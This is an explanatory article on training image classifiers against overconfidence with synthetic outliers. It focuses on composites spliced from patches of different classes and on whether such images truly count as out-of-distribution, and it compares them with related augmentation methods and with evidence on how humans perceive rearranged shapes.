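# Spliced images as synthetic outliers: building them from patches of different classes, and whether they count as out-of-distribution

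## Why classifiers are trained on made-up outliers

An image classifier learns from labelled examples to sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. In use, it also receives pictures that fit none of these classes, and it often labels those with high confidence too. One remedy is to train it on outliers as well, which are pictures outside every class, for which the correct output is equal probability for every class. Researchers first took outliers from other photo collections. Some now make their own, and one easy way is to cut training images of different classes into patches and splice the patches into a composite that shows no recognizable object.

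### An output with no room for "none of these"

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, a score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. With $z_k$ for the score of class $k$,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a classifier's scores are 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for truck, softmax converts them to probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The prediction is "cat", and the confidence is the largest probability, 0.936. Many papers call this number the maximum softmax probability, and *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) describes it as the usual baseline for spotting errors.

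A classifier's softmax probabilities sum to one whatever the picture shows. Softmax keeps only the differences between scores, so scores of −5 for cat and −8 and −9 for the other two classes give 94% cat, even though the evidence for all three is weak. With K classes, the highest probability can't fall below 1/K. The least confident output of a ten-class network is therefore 10% for each class, which still leaves no probability for anything outside the ten classes. For this reason, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes such a model as misspecified, even after training on outliers. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) cites papers from 2016 to 2024 that warn against reading these probabilities as a measure of the model's uncertainty.

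Even so, deployed vision models accept confident predictions automatically, as Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. They study wrong predictions on images of known classes, but automatic acceptance also lets through confident predictions on images that belong to no known class.

The usual term for an image from the same source as the training data is in-distribution (ID), and any other image is out-of-distribution (OOD). This is loose, and papers disagree about how to tighten it, but it is enough for reading the experiments. Most of them train on one public dataset and test on others:

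- CIFAR-10 holds small colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of animal and vehicle.
- CIFAR-100 holds photographs of the same size in 100 other classes, some of them close relatives (CIFAR-10 has trucks, CIFAR-100 has pickup trucks).
- SVHN consists of photographed house numbers.
- LSUN consists of scenes; many tests use only its classrooms.
- Textures consists of surfaces and patterns.
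- ImageNet, in its standard version, has 1.3 million larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10 and reported its mean maximum confidence (MMC), the average confidence over a set of images. The MMC was 97.98% on CIFAR-10 test images, where the error rate was 5.79%. It was 84.22% on house numbers (SVHN), 85.98% on CIFAR-100 and 86.28% on Textures. House numbers belong to none of CIFAR-10's ten classes, so the MMC on SVHN should be close to 10%. The measured value varies between training runs. In *CODEs*, Tang, Miao and colleagues (2021) used the same architecture and training set and measured 73.38% on SVHN, which is lower but still far too high.

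The best-known older demonstration, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014), used images found by deliberate search. The search started from random images, altered them at random, and kept an altered image whenever it raised the classifier's confidence in some class. With a network for handwritten digits (MNIST), fewer than 50 rounds produced images that looked nothing like digits but that the network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. Fooling an ImageNet network was harder. Altering individual pixels gave a median confidence of only 21.59% across the 1,000 classes after 20,000 rounds, although 45 classes reached 99%. Evolving regular patterns instead gave a median of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds.

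Their leading explanation is that a classifier divides the whole space of possible images into regions, one or more per class, and the region for "starfish" can be vastly larger than the part of it that starfish photographs occupy. An image deep inside the region gets high confidence even if it is far from every training photograph. The SVHN figures show that high confidence also occurs on house numbers, which, unlike the fooling images, nobody selected to deceive the network.

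### Measuring the overlap

MMC is computed over one set of images at a time. Detection requires the confidences of ID and OOD images to be separate enough that a threshold can accept the ID images and reject the OOD ones. Suppose a classifier gives five ID images the confidences 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and five OOD images 0.92, 0.85, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.40. The MMC is 88.2% for the ID images and 67.4% for the OOD images.

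AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. There are 25 pairs to compare here.

| Confidence of the ID image | OOD images that score lower |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 5 |
| 0.97 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 4 |
| 0.60 | 2 |

The ID image wins 21 of the 25 comparisons, so the AUROC is 84%. Pure chance would give 50%.

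FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted when the threshold is low enough to accept 95% of the ID images. With only five ID images, 95% means all five, so the threshold is 0.60 and three of the five OOD images are also accepted, giving an FPR95 of 60%. If the single ID image with a confidence of 0.60 had a confidence of 0.91 instead, FPR95 would fall to 20%, while AUROC would rise only to 92%.

AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores, not their level. A classifier with a confidence of 0.99 on every ID image and 0.98 on every OOD image would have a perfect AUROC but be badly overconfident on the OOD images. In practice, a network can also be much less confident on OOD images on average and still separate them poorly from ID images. The ImageNet network of Tang and colleagues (2026) had an MMC of 79.70% on its own test images and between 36% and 48% on five OOD sets, but its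 FPR95 on those sets ranged from 53% to 72%.

### Outlier Exposure

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) proposed training a classifier on two streams of images, and most later work on training with outliers either builds on or criticizes this method. In-distribution images get the ordinary loss, which falls as the correct class gains probability. Images from an outside collection, which need no labels, get a second loss that is smallest when all the class probabilities are equal. A weight, 0.5 in the paper's image experiments, sets how much the second loss counts.

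Nobody can list in advance everything a classifier will meet, so the method is useful only if it also works on kinds of image that are missing from the outside collection. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore tested on different datasets from those that supplied the training outliers. For the CIFAR classifiers, they took the training outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection scraped from the web, and removed every CIFAR picture from it. Average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100. For Tiny ImageNet, a low-resolution, 200-class subset of ImageNet, it rose from 64.9% to 92.2% with training outliers from other ImageNet categories. The CIFAR-10 classifier's error rose only from 5.16% to 5.27%.

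They define FPR95 as the share of ID images that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of the outliers. This reverses the definition above, and in the example with ten images it gives 40% instead of 60%. Their drop from 34.9% to 9.5% on CIFAR-10 is large, but it is not comparable with FPR95 figures from papers that use the other definition.

Outlier Exposure is still a standard point of comparison. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests it in a deliberately hard setting, with 100 ImageNet classes as in-distribution data and 800 others as the outliers. It reached an AUROC of 85.78% and an FPR95 of 69.17%.

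### The trouble with borrowed outliers

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that an outside collection of outliers must be scraped, curated or downloaded. For everyday photographs, the number of images needed is not a strong objection, because Hendrycks and colleagues did nearly as well with 50,000 of the tiny images as with the full set. Choosing the images is harder. When they made outliers by adding noise to training images, the classifier did not learn to detect other kinds of anomaly. Using CIFAR-10 pictures as outliers hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, outliers from 30 CIFAR-100 classes worked clearly better than outliers from ten, and using more than 50 classes added little. Tang and colleagues (2021) call the best choice of collection an open question.

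Collecting OOD data is a bigger problem outside everyday photographs. According to *TagFog* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), such data take a lot of time or money to obtain in some applications. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant disease images, tries a classifier with an extra class for OOD images, and describes knowing and labelling those images at training time as a "strong but operationally demanding assumption".

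The other difficulty is that the classifier may learn to recognise only the kind of outliers in its training collection. Nguyen and colleagues found an early example. They gave their ImageNet network a 1,001st class, filled it with 9,000 fooling images and retrained. The median confidence reached by a new search for fooling images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the network had learned the look of the pattern generator, and it also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures that people had bred with the same kind of generator into the fooling class. On handwritten digits, fifteen rounds of retraining gave no protection against new fooling images.

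Outlier Exposure can improve detection of outliers unlike those used in training, but the gains nearly vanish when the OOD images resemble the training classes, the case known as near-OOD. Training a house-number classifier with only natural photographs as outliers raised its AUROC for detecting icons and emojis from 96.4% to 99.8%. For a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10 images, however, Hendrycks and colleagues report an AUROC of 75.4% before exposure and 75.7% after. For a classifier of 365 kinds of scene, tested on scenes of 69 other kinds, AUROC rose only from 61.5% to 63.1%, although the training outliers came from thousands of ImageNet categories. *BootOOD* (2025) questions whether even a carefully chosen collection of outliers will match the fine distinctions of a near-OOD task, and *GAFD-CC* (2025) warns of a bias toward the types of outlier seen in training.

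Similarity of style seems to matter too. In 2021 experiments by Tang and colleagues, Outlier Exposure with the tiny web images cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's MMC on house numbers (SVHN) from 73.38% to 10.48%. The same images raised a Fashion-MNIST clothing classifier's MMC on handwritten digits from 71.32% to 80.34%. Tang and colleagues attribute the first result to the web images being similar in style to the CIFAR and SVHN test sets, though I would not rely on the size of that drop.

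In the 2026 comparison by Tang and colleagues, the same method on the same pair of datasets lowered the MMC only from 84.22% to 55.82%, so the result must depend heavily on the details of training.

Outlier exposure trains a network to give every class equal probability on a wide range of images, which can also make it less confident on unusual pictures of the known classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that accuracy on such pictures fell by more than 10%.

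### Making outliers instead

Outliers made from the training images don't have to be collected, which is the reason *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives for generating them. It is less clear that they teach the classifier anything useful. When Hendrycks and colleagues tried images distorted with noise, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern. They also tried images from a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one learns to produce images that the other cannot tell from real ones. Those images raised the AUROC of a CIFAR-10 classifier from 88.1% to 89.6%, while fine-tuning the same classifier on real outliers raised it to 97.2%.

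A composite may have an advantage over noise. Every patch comes from a real training photograph, so the classifier cannot reject the composite for its colours or textures. Tang and colleagues (2021) start from such composites and then use a generative network to make them look even more like training images.

They also argue that composites are OOD in the first place. Among all possible images, they count as ID those that could carry one of the K class labels, and as OOD all the rest. A composite visually belongs to no category, they write, and is therefore OOD. The argument has two steps:

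1. A composite of patches from different classes belongs to none of the classes.
2. An image that belongs to none of the classes is out-of-distribution.

One can check the first step by looking at composites. The second depends on what "out-of-distribution" means. Under the loose definition given earlier, an out-of-distribution image is one from a different source than the training data. The second step does not immediately follow under that definition, because every patch of a composite comes from the training data.

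## Cutting and splicing: how a composite is made

In *CODEs*, Tang and colleagues build a composite from training images alone, in two operations that they call slicing and splicing. Slicing cuts an image $x$ into a grid of $k$ by $k$ equal patches:

$$\{p_0^x, p_1^x, \ldots, p_{k^2-1}^x\} = OP_{slice}(x, k)$$

The subscript is the patch's place in the grid, and the superscript is the image it comes from. Splicing takes $k^2$ source images and uses one patch from each:

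$$\bar{x} = OP_{splice}([p_0^{x^0}, p_1^{x^1}, \ldots, p_{k^2-1}^{x^{k^2-1}}], k)$$

Patch 0 comes from image 0, patch 1 from image 1, and so on, and each patch keeps its position from the source image. The resulting composite $\bar{x}$ is the same size as a training image. Tang and colleagues call it a seed example because a generative network then alters it.

Their illustration uses $k = 3$, but their experiments use $k = 2$. With $k = 2$ and four CIFAR-10 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, each patch measures 16 by 16. One possible composite, with rows and columns counted from 0, is:

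| Patch | Source | Rows | Columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, top left | cat | 0–15 | 0–15 |
| 1, top right | truck | 0–15 | 16–31 |
| 2, bottom left | ship | 16–31 | 0–15 |
| 3, bottom right | frog | 16–31 | 16–31 |

In an image of $n$ by $n$ pixels, the pixel in row $r$ and column $c$ belongs to patch

$$t = k\left\lfloor \frac{kr}{n} \right\rfloor + \left\lfloor \frac{kc}{n} \right\rfloor$$

For row 20 and column 5, $t = 2 \cdot 1 + 0 = 2$, so the pixel gets its colour from the same position in the ship photograph. Three quarters of each source photograph goes unused.

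Because patches keep their places, each quarter of a composite has the same distribution as the corresponding quarter of a training image, provided the sources come at random from a training set with equally large classes. A classifier that saw only one quarter could not tell a composite from a training image. It would need to see the seams or how the quarters fit together.

### A weak rule about classes

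The splicing formula has one condition. With $c(x)$ for the class of image $x$, it is

$$\left(c(x^0) = c(x^1) = \ldots = c(x^{k^2-1})\right) = \text{False}$$

The formula excludes only composites whose patches all come from one class, so three patches of cat and one of truck are acceptable. Tang and colleagues also write that the patches come from images "with different categories", which could mean that no two patches share a class. That stricter rule would be impossible to follow with ten classes and a 4 by 4 grid, which has sixteen patches.

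How often all four patches get the same class depends on the number of classes. The counts below are not from the paper and assume that each patch gets its class at random, with all classes equally likely. The rule then excludes 10 of the 10,000 possible arrangements with ten classes, and 2 of the 16 with two classes.

| Classes of the four patches | Ten classes | Share | Two classes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
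| Three from one class, one from another | 10 × 4 × 9 = 360 | 3.6% | 2 × 4 × 1 = 8 | 57.1% |
| Two from one class, two from another | 3 × 10 × 9 = 270 | 2.7% | 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 | 42.9% |
| Two from one class, the others from two more | 6 × 10 × 9 × 8 = 4,320 | 43.2% | 0 | 0% |
| Four different classes | 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 | 50.5% | 0 | 0% |
| All permitted arrangements | 9,990 | 100% | 14 | 100% |

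When three of a CIFAR-10 composite's four patches share a class, there are ten choices for that class, four positions for the odd patch, and nine choices for the odd patch's class. About one in 28 CIFAR-10 composites that mix classes is therefore three quarters one class. For a classifier that only separates cats from dogs, the share is more than half.

The three matching patches would normally come from three different photographs, so the composite shows one corner from each of three cats. The rule doesn't require different photographs, though. If the same photograph were drawn all three times, the composite would be that photograph with one corner replaced, but this will almost never happen with random draws from tens of thousands of images.

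When there are many classes, a finer grid makes it less likely that one class fills most of the composite. With nine patches and ten classes, one class fills five or more patches in only 0.9% of permitted composites. With two classes, one class always fills at least five. For four-patch composites from CIFAR-10, requiring four different classes would be an easy fix, since half of the permitted composites already meet that condition, but this is impossible with only two classes.

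### Other ways to cut and paste

A jigsaw image is made from a single photograph, so its colours, lighting and background still match after the patches are rearranged. Sinha, Ayush and colleagues (2021), in *Negative Data Augmentation*, cut an image into a grid and shuffle the patches into any order except the original. A 2 by 2 grid has 23 such orders. Nine of them move every patch, and the other 14 leave one or two in place. Chen and colleagues use jigsaw images as fake outliers, with a 4 by 4 grid for CIFAR and an 8 by 8 grid for 100 classes of ImageNet. They point out that patches of pure background appear in both the real image and its jigsaw version, so the classifier has to rely on the object to tell them apart.

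Stitching joins half of one image to half of another, side by side or one above the other. Sinha and colleagues require two different images, but both can come from the same class. In a dataset with ten classes of equal size, about one random pair in ten would share a class.

CutMix pastes one rectangle from a second image into the first. Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, write it with a mask $M$ that is 0 inside the rectangle and 1 elsewhere:

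$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_A + (1 - M) \odot x_B$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The rectangle comes from the same location in both images. Its sides are $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ times those of the image, so it covers a fraction $1-\lambda$ of the area. With $\lambda = 0.6$, a 32 by 32 image gets a patch of about 20 by 20 pixels. Sinha and colleagues restrict the sides to between a third and a half of the image's, so the patch covers only 11% to 25% of the first photograph. Before *CutMix*, Summers and Dinneen's *Improved Mixed-Example Data Augmentation* (2018) used a method called "random square", which replaced a square of 16 by 16 pixels. *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) calls the two methods visually equivalent.

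Mosaics can also have unequal tiles. *Data Augmentation using Random Image Cropping and Patching for Deep CNNs* (Takahashi, Matsubara and Uehara, 2018) divides the new image into four rectangles at a random point and fills each from a different photograph. If the point lies three quarters of the way across and down, the tiles cover 56%, 19%, 19% and 6% of the picture. The crops come from random positions in their sources, so a patch of sky can end up at the bottom. *Unproportional Mosaicing* (Molek, Hurtik and colleagues, 2023) uses a single photograph, splits it repeatedly at random positions, and swaps the contents of the rectangles. Since the rectangles differ in size, each piece must stretch or shrink to fit its new place.

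These operations leave different things intact:

| Operation | Local texture | Object parts | Overall layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slicing and splicing, 2 by 2 | Intact except at seams | One quarter of each of four photographs | Patches in their usual places, but they don't continue one another |
| Jigsaw, 2 by 2 | Intact except at seams | Everything from one photograph, cut at the seams | Scrambled |
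| Stitching | Intact except at one seam | Half of each of two photographs | Coherent within each half |
| CutMix | Intact except around the rectangle | Most of one object if the rectangle is small | Largely that of the first photograph if the rectangle is small |
| Four-photograph mosaic | Intact except at seams | A large tile can hold a whole object, a small one only background | Coherent only within a tile |
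| Unequal mosaic of one photograph | Stretched, blurred or sharpened | Nearly everything, distorted | Scrambled |

Most of these methods come from work on improving accuracy, where the composite keeps its class label or gets a mixture of labels. The exceptions are Sinha and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, who, like Tang and colleagues, use them to make pictures that a network should learn to treat as wrong. Sinha and colleagues prefer operations that preserve local features and break global ones, because convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, are good at capturing local features but not necessarily global ones. Their evidence that the local features survive comes from a generative adversarial network trained on CIFAR-10 without jigsaw images. Its discriminator, the part that learns to reject fakes, gave a real image and its jigsaw version nearly the same score.

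### Patch size

Smaller patches destroy more of each object but create more seams. In an image of 32 by 32 pixels, 12% of the pixels touch a seam with a 2 by 2 grid, 34% with a 4 by 4 grid and 68% with an 8 by 8 grid, whose patches are only 4 pixels wide. In an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, only 12% of the pixels touch a seam with the 8 by 8 grid, and each patch is 28 pixels wide, nearly as large as a whole CIFAR image. The same grid can therefore leave a recognisable eye or wheel in one dataset and a few coloured dots in another.

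In the extreme case, each patch is a single pixel. Summers and Dinneen tried this with two images, choosing at random which image supplies each pixel. Each pixel keeps the colour and position it had in its source photograph, but the texture is gone.

Two experiments favour large patches. Sinha and colleagues found that a 2 by 2 grid worked best for their jigsaw images. Tang and colleagues trained CIFAR-100 classifiers with composites from grids of four sizes and measured the average MMC on OOD images, where lower is better. It was 43.64% for $k = 2$, 47.89% for $k = 4$, 46.32% for $k = 6$ and 48.39% for $k = 8$. However, the generative network had already altered these composites, and Tang and colleagues suspect that smaller patches gave it too much freedom, so their result doesn't settle which patch size is best for raw composites.

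Later processing can also undo the splice. Chen and colleagues randomly crop every training image, sometimes to as little as 20% of its area, and enlarge the crop to full size. A crop that small is about 45% as wide as the image, so it can fit inside one patch of a 2 by 2 grid and show only part of one photograph. With the 4 by 4 grid that they use, the crop always crosses a seam.

### Averaging instead of splicing

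Images of two classes can also be combined by averaging their pixels. *VoronoiPatches* (2022) calls this linear mixing, in contrast to non-linear methods that combine parts of images spatially. The best-known version, mixup, computes

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_1 + (1 - \lambda) x_2$$

with a random $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If a pixel has brightness 200 in one photograph and 40 in the other, an equal average gives it 120. A splice gives it either 200 or 40. Averaging two unrelated images of equal contrast also lowers the contrast to about 71%, because the variance halves. A variant that Summers and Dinneen describe, BC+, divides by $\sqrt{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$, where $p$ is the weight of the first image. At $p = 0.5$ this is 0.71, which restores the lost contrast.

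Takahashi and colleagues argue that averaging creates pixel-level features found in no original image, while splicing creates them only at the seams. Yun and colleagues likewise call mixup images "locally ambiguous and unnatural". Both teams were promoting their own splicing methods, but the formulas clearly show the difference. At large scale, however, averaging can preserve more of the originals than splicing does. Takahashi and colleagues show an average of a penguin and an aircraft in which both remain whole and recognisable because their backgrounds are plain, whereas cropping would have removed much of each.

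Sinha and colleagues compared the two approaches by giving altered training images to a discriminator as extra fakes. They then used the Fréchet Inception Distance to measure how far the generated images were from real ones, with lower scores being better.

| Extra fakes | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.64 | 22.19 | 26.80 |
| Jigsaw | 12.61 | 19.72 | 23.94 |
| Stitching | 13.97 | 20.99 | 26.08 |
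| CutMix | 15.01 | 20.78 | 25.34 |
| Mixup | 17.29 | 22.21 | 24.45 |

On both CIFAR sets, all three kinds of cut-and-paste image helped more than averaged images did. On STL-10, another set of everyday photographs, averaged images did better than stitching and CutMix. The experiment tested image generation, so it is only indirect evidence on how to make a classifier less confident.

### The Universum

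Training on examples that belong to none of the classes predates these methods. Vladimir Vapnik proposed the framework in books published in 1998 and 2006, and *Inference with the Universum* (Weston, Collobert and colleagues, 2006) turned it into an algorithm. For a problem with two classes, the Universum is a set of unlabelled examples from the same domain that are "known not to belong to either class". Letters or mathematical symbols would qualify if the task is to recognise handwritten digits.

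Their classifier is a support vector machine, whose output $f(x)$ is positive for one class and negative for the other. Each Universum example $x^*$ adds a penalty proportional to

$$U[f(x^*)] = \max(0,\ |f(x^*)| - \varepsilon)$$

An output of zero indicates neither class. The penalty is zero while the output stays within $\varepsilon$ of that point, and grows beyond it. Many classifiers can fit the same training data, and the penalty favours those for which a small change would flip the decision on many Universum examples.

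Weston and colleagues tested it on telling handwritten 5s from 8s. One Universum consisted of averages, each the pixel-by-pixel mean of a random 5 and a random 8. Another had every pixel drawn independently from the values at that position in the training set. This amounts to slicing and splicing with one-pixel patches, each from a different random digit. The test errors, in percent, were:

| Universum | 500 training digits | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
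|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.96 | 1.38 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Uniform random noise | 1.95 | 1.37 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Pixels drawn independently | 1.72 | 1.17 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Averages of a 5 and an 8 | 1.68 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Real digits other than 5 and 8 | 1.60 | 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

Averages beat one-pixel splices at every training size and did about as well as real digits of other classes. Weston and colleagues did not try larger patches, which would have preserved the strokes, so the comparison is weak evidence about composites like those in *CODEs*. They also measured accuracy on 5s and 8s rather than confidence on unfamiliar images.

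Noise did not help, which fits what Hendrycks and colleagues later saw when they used noise as outliers. The choice of digit also mattered. In a separate test with 1,000 training digits, using only 3s as the Universum cut the error from 1.19% to 0.62%, while using only 7s cut it to 1.08%. Weston and colleagues explain that a 3 contains most of the strokes that 5s and 8s share, so the penalty makes the classifier give those strokes less weight. *An Analysis of Inference with the Universum* (Chapelle, Agarwal and colleagues, 2007) later linked the algorithm to an ordinary support vector machine working in a projection of the data, which is consistent with that explanation.

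## Does a composite belong to no class?

In the Universum experiments, every handwritten 3 came with a label, so Weston and colleagues knew that it was neither a 5 nor an 8. Composites have no label of their own. Tang and colleagues conclude that their composites are OOD because the images "do not belong to any categories visually", and show examples in a figure. They also judge the altered versions by eye, reporting that they "could not induce any categories on them" when they looked at examples made from CIFAR-100. The main paper describes no study in which other people tried to label the images.

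The method makes thousands of composites, so a handful of examples can show that some of them don't look like anything in particular, but not how many.

What counts as belonging to a class is also unclear, because Tang and colleagues don't specify who or what decides whether an image could carry a label. Later, to explain why composites improve accuracy, they suggest that composites lie between the decision boundaries of several classes. This is different from belonging to no class, since a picture halfway between a cat and a truck might show neither or both.

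### Judging a composite by its sources

By the simplest criterion, a composite has no class if its source photographs have different labels, regardless of what the composite looks like. The splicing formula uses this rule.

In *DMR*, Choi and Na encoded several images as vectors, averaged the vectors, and used a generative network to turn the average back into an image. They recommend using images of different classes, but some results still clearly resembled one class. To fix this, they subtract the average vector of each image's class from that image's vector before mixing. They blended images instead of splicing them, so spliced composites could resemble one class more or less often.

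A limit on area is slightly stricter. Requiring that no class fill more than half of the picture excludes composites with three patches from one class. But this limits the area of the patches rather than the objects in them. A frog of 12 by 12 pixels fills only 14% of a CIFAR image and fits inside one patch of a 2 by 2 grid.

One could detect the frog by checking whether any object is still whole, using a segmentation mask, which marks the pixels that belong to the object, or a saliency map, which estimates the pixels that matter most. A 2 by 2 grid always cuts an object in the centre of its photograph, where the seams cross, and any object wider than 16 pixels. If the 12-pixel frog is equally likely to be anywhere in its photograph, it misses both seams in 23% of positions. The composite uses only one of the photograph's four patches, so it contains the whole frog about 6% of the time.

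This criterion misses objects that people can recognise from a part. It also depends on good masks, and CIFAR comes only with labels. A trained classifier can supply a rough substitute. An earlier method, KIRBY, uses a classifier to find and erase the key regions of an image, but Choi and Na report that some of the resulting images still showed their class.

### Asking a classifier

Using a trained classifier's uncertainty to decide whether a composite is classless is circular, because composites are meant to correct classifiers that are confident when they shouldn't be.

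Tang and colleagues measured the MMC of an ordinary ResNet-18 on original images and on raw composites:

| Images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 98.40% | 91.28% | 99.42% |
| Composites | 72.53% | 38.90% | 72.37% |

The network's confidence was lower on the composites in all three datasets, so it did respond to the splicing. But its 72% confidence on house-number composites can't be interpreted without knowing what they show. The network is badly overconfident if they show no digit, but much of its confidence is justified if many of them still do.

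*Image Background Serves as Good Proxy for Out-of-Distribution Data* (Pei, 2023) bases a training method on the classifier's own predictions. The last layers of a convolutional network keep a rough map of the image, in which each cell corresponds to one region. Pei applies the classifier to each cell separately. Cells where its confidence in the photograph's true class is below 5% become OOD examples, those where it is at least 95% become ID examples, and the rest are not used to train the network to separate the two. Confidence tends to be high on the main object and low on the background, so most of the OOD examples should be background.

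However, part of an image can score low for the true class and still belong to another class. For example, a photograph labelled "tabby" might show the cat on a studio couch. The couch would get a low score for "tabby" and become an OOD example, even though "studio couch" is also one of the ImageNet classes used in training.

A classifier can also use the background to identify a class when the object is missing. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (Baker, Lu and colleagues, 2018) cites work by Zhu, Xie and Yuille, who removed the object from photographs and found that networks still classified them reliably better than chance. A network could therefore be fairly confident that a composite made only of grass and sky shows a horse, even though no person would say so.

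### ReSmooth

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *ReSmooth*, use a trained network in a more careful way. Their subject is data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of the training images. Strong alterations push some copies outside the original distribution, and ReSmooth tries to identify those copies so that it can treat them differently. It works as follows:

1. Train a network on the original images, with only mild changes such as random crops and flips.
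2. Feed it both original and altered images, and compute the loss of each, $\ell = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the image's known class.
3. Take the logarithm of every loss and fit a mixture of two bell curves to the results. The curve with the lower mean represents the original distribution.
4. For each altered image, compute the probability $w$ that it belongs to the lower curve.

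With $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ for the shares of images in the two curves, and $\mathcal{N}_0$ and $\mathcal{N}_1$ for the curves themselves,

$$w = \frac{\pi_0\,\mathcal{N}_0(\log \ell)}{\pi_0\,\mathcal{N}_0(\log \ell) + \pi_1\,\mathcal{N}_1(\log \ell)}$$

Most losses are close to zero, and taking the logarithm spreads them out. When the known class gets a probability of 0.99, 0.5 or 0.01, the loss is 0.01, 0.69 or 4.61, and its logarithm is −4.6, −0.4 or 1.5.

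Suppose, with invented numbers, that the curves have means of −5 and 0 and standard deviations of 1.5, and that 70% of the images belong to the lower curve. If the network gives an altered image's known class a probability of 0.87, the logarithm of the loss is about −2, which gives $w = 0.43$. The test would then rate the image as slightly more likely to be outside the distribution than inside it, even though the network assigns 87% probability to the right class.

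Many of the images that fail this test still have a class. Wang and colleagues sorted 100 of them from each dataset by hand. In the CIFAR-100 sample, most still showed the same thing as before to a human viewer, but the network now got them wrong. The network labeled most of the others correctly, but with low confidence. Most of the house-number images had lost the digit. The ImageNet sample was mixed and also included images with several objects, for which more than one label was reasonable.

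A training experiment supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues trained a network only on altered images that failed ReSmooth's test, and it reached 78.00% accuracy on the ordinary test set. Training on the same number of altered images that passed gave 79.31%. Training on images without a class could not have worked nearly so well, so ReSmooth's test must measure something other than class membership.

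The test also requires the correct class, and a composite can have four source classes. One could use the class with the lowest loss, but that loss is $-\log$ of the confidence, so the test would amount to a confidence threshold and be circular in the same way as before.

Wang and colleagues assume that all cut-up, or jigsaw, images are OOD and do not apply the test to them. But they also assume that a jigsaw image keeps its class, and they train on it with a softened version of the original label. For a ResNet-18, this raised accuracy from 95.41% to 96.02% on CIFAR-10 and from 78.01% to 79.56% on CIFAR-100. Softening the labels of all images, shuffled or not, gave 78.95% on CIFAR-100, so some of the gain comes from the softening alone.

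ReSmooth therefore labels a shuffled photograph of a cat as a cat, with slight uncertainty, while Chen and colleagues, who use jigsaw images as fake outliers, treat it as belonging to no class.

### What people see in rearranged objects

In Tang and colleagues' argument, "visually" should mean that people can't see a class in the picture. The closest measurements come from research on human vision, which uses simpler pictures than composites.

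Baker and colleagues rearranged the parts of black silhouettes of six objects, which changed the overall shape but kept most of the local edges. Ten students saw these for one second each, mixed with 24 intact silhouettes of other objects, and wrote down what each picture showed. They then repeated the task with unlimited time. The table gives the number of students, out of ten, who named each rearranged object correctly.

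| Object | Unlimited time | One second |
|---|---|---|
| Violin | 8 | 4 |
| Camel | 6 | 4 |
| Microphone | 3 | 4 |
| Shirt | 3 | 2 |
| Warplane | 2 | 2 |
| Hammer | 0 | 1 |

With unlimited time, the students named 36.67% of the rearranged objects and 94.8% of the intact ones. With one second to look, they named 23.33% and 96.67% according to the results section, but the abstract and the counts in the table give 28% for the rearranged objects. The difference is three answers out of sixty and changes little. The same students did both rounds, so some of the improvement on the violin and the camel could come from seeing them twice.

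Another ten people saw the same six silhouettes, now with jagged edges but an intact overall shape, and named 91.67% of them after one second. They relied much more on the arrangement of the parts than on the fine detail of the outline.

People can name a rearranged object without accepting it as a member of the class. One student described the rearranged violin as "some pieces of a broken guitar". According to Baker and colleagues, every observer said that the rearranged objects were not real versions of the originals, even when they recognised parts. The violin therefore counts as belonging to no class if the criterion is that people deny the picture shows a violin, but not if the criterion is that they can't name it.

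Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, ran a related experiment with animal silhouettes, again disrupting the configuration while preserving local features. Baker (2022) published the study's data in *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature of Human Shape Perception*. The data distinguish whole animals from fragmented ones and from "Frankensteins", which have the right local features in the wrong places. A trade-press account, *Brightest AI Models Don’t Match Human Visual Processing*, reports that Frankensteins confuse people but not networks.

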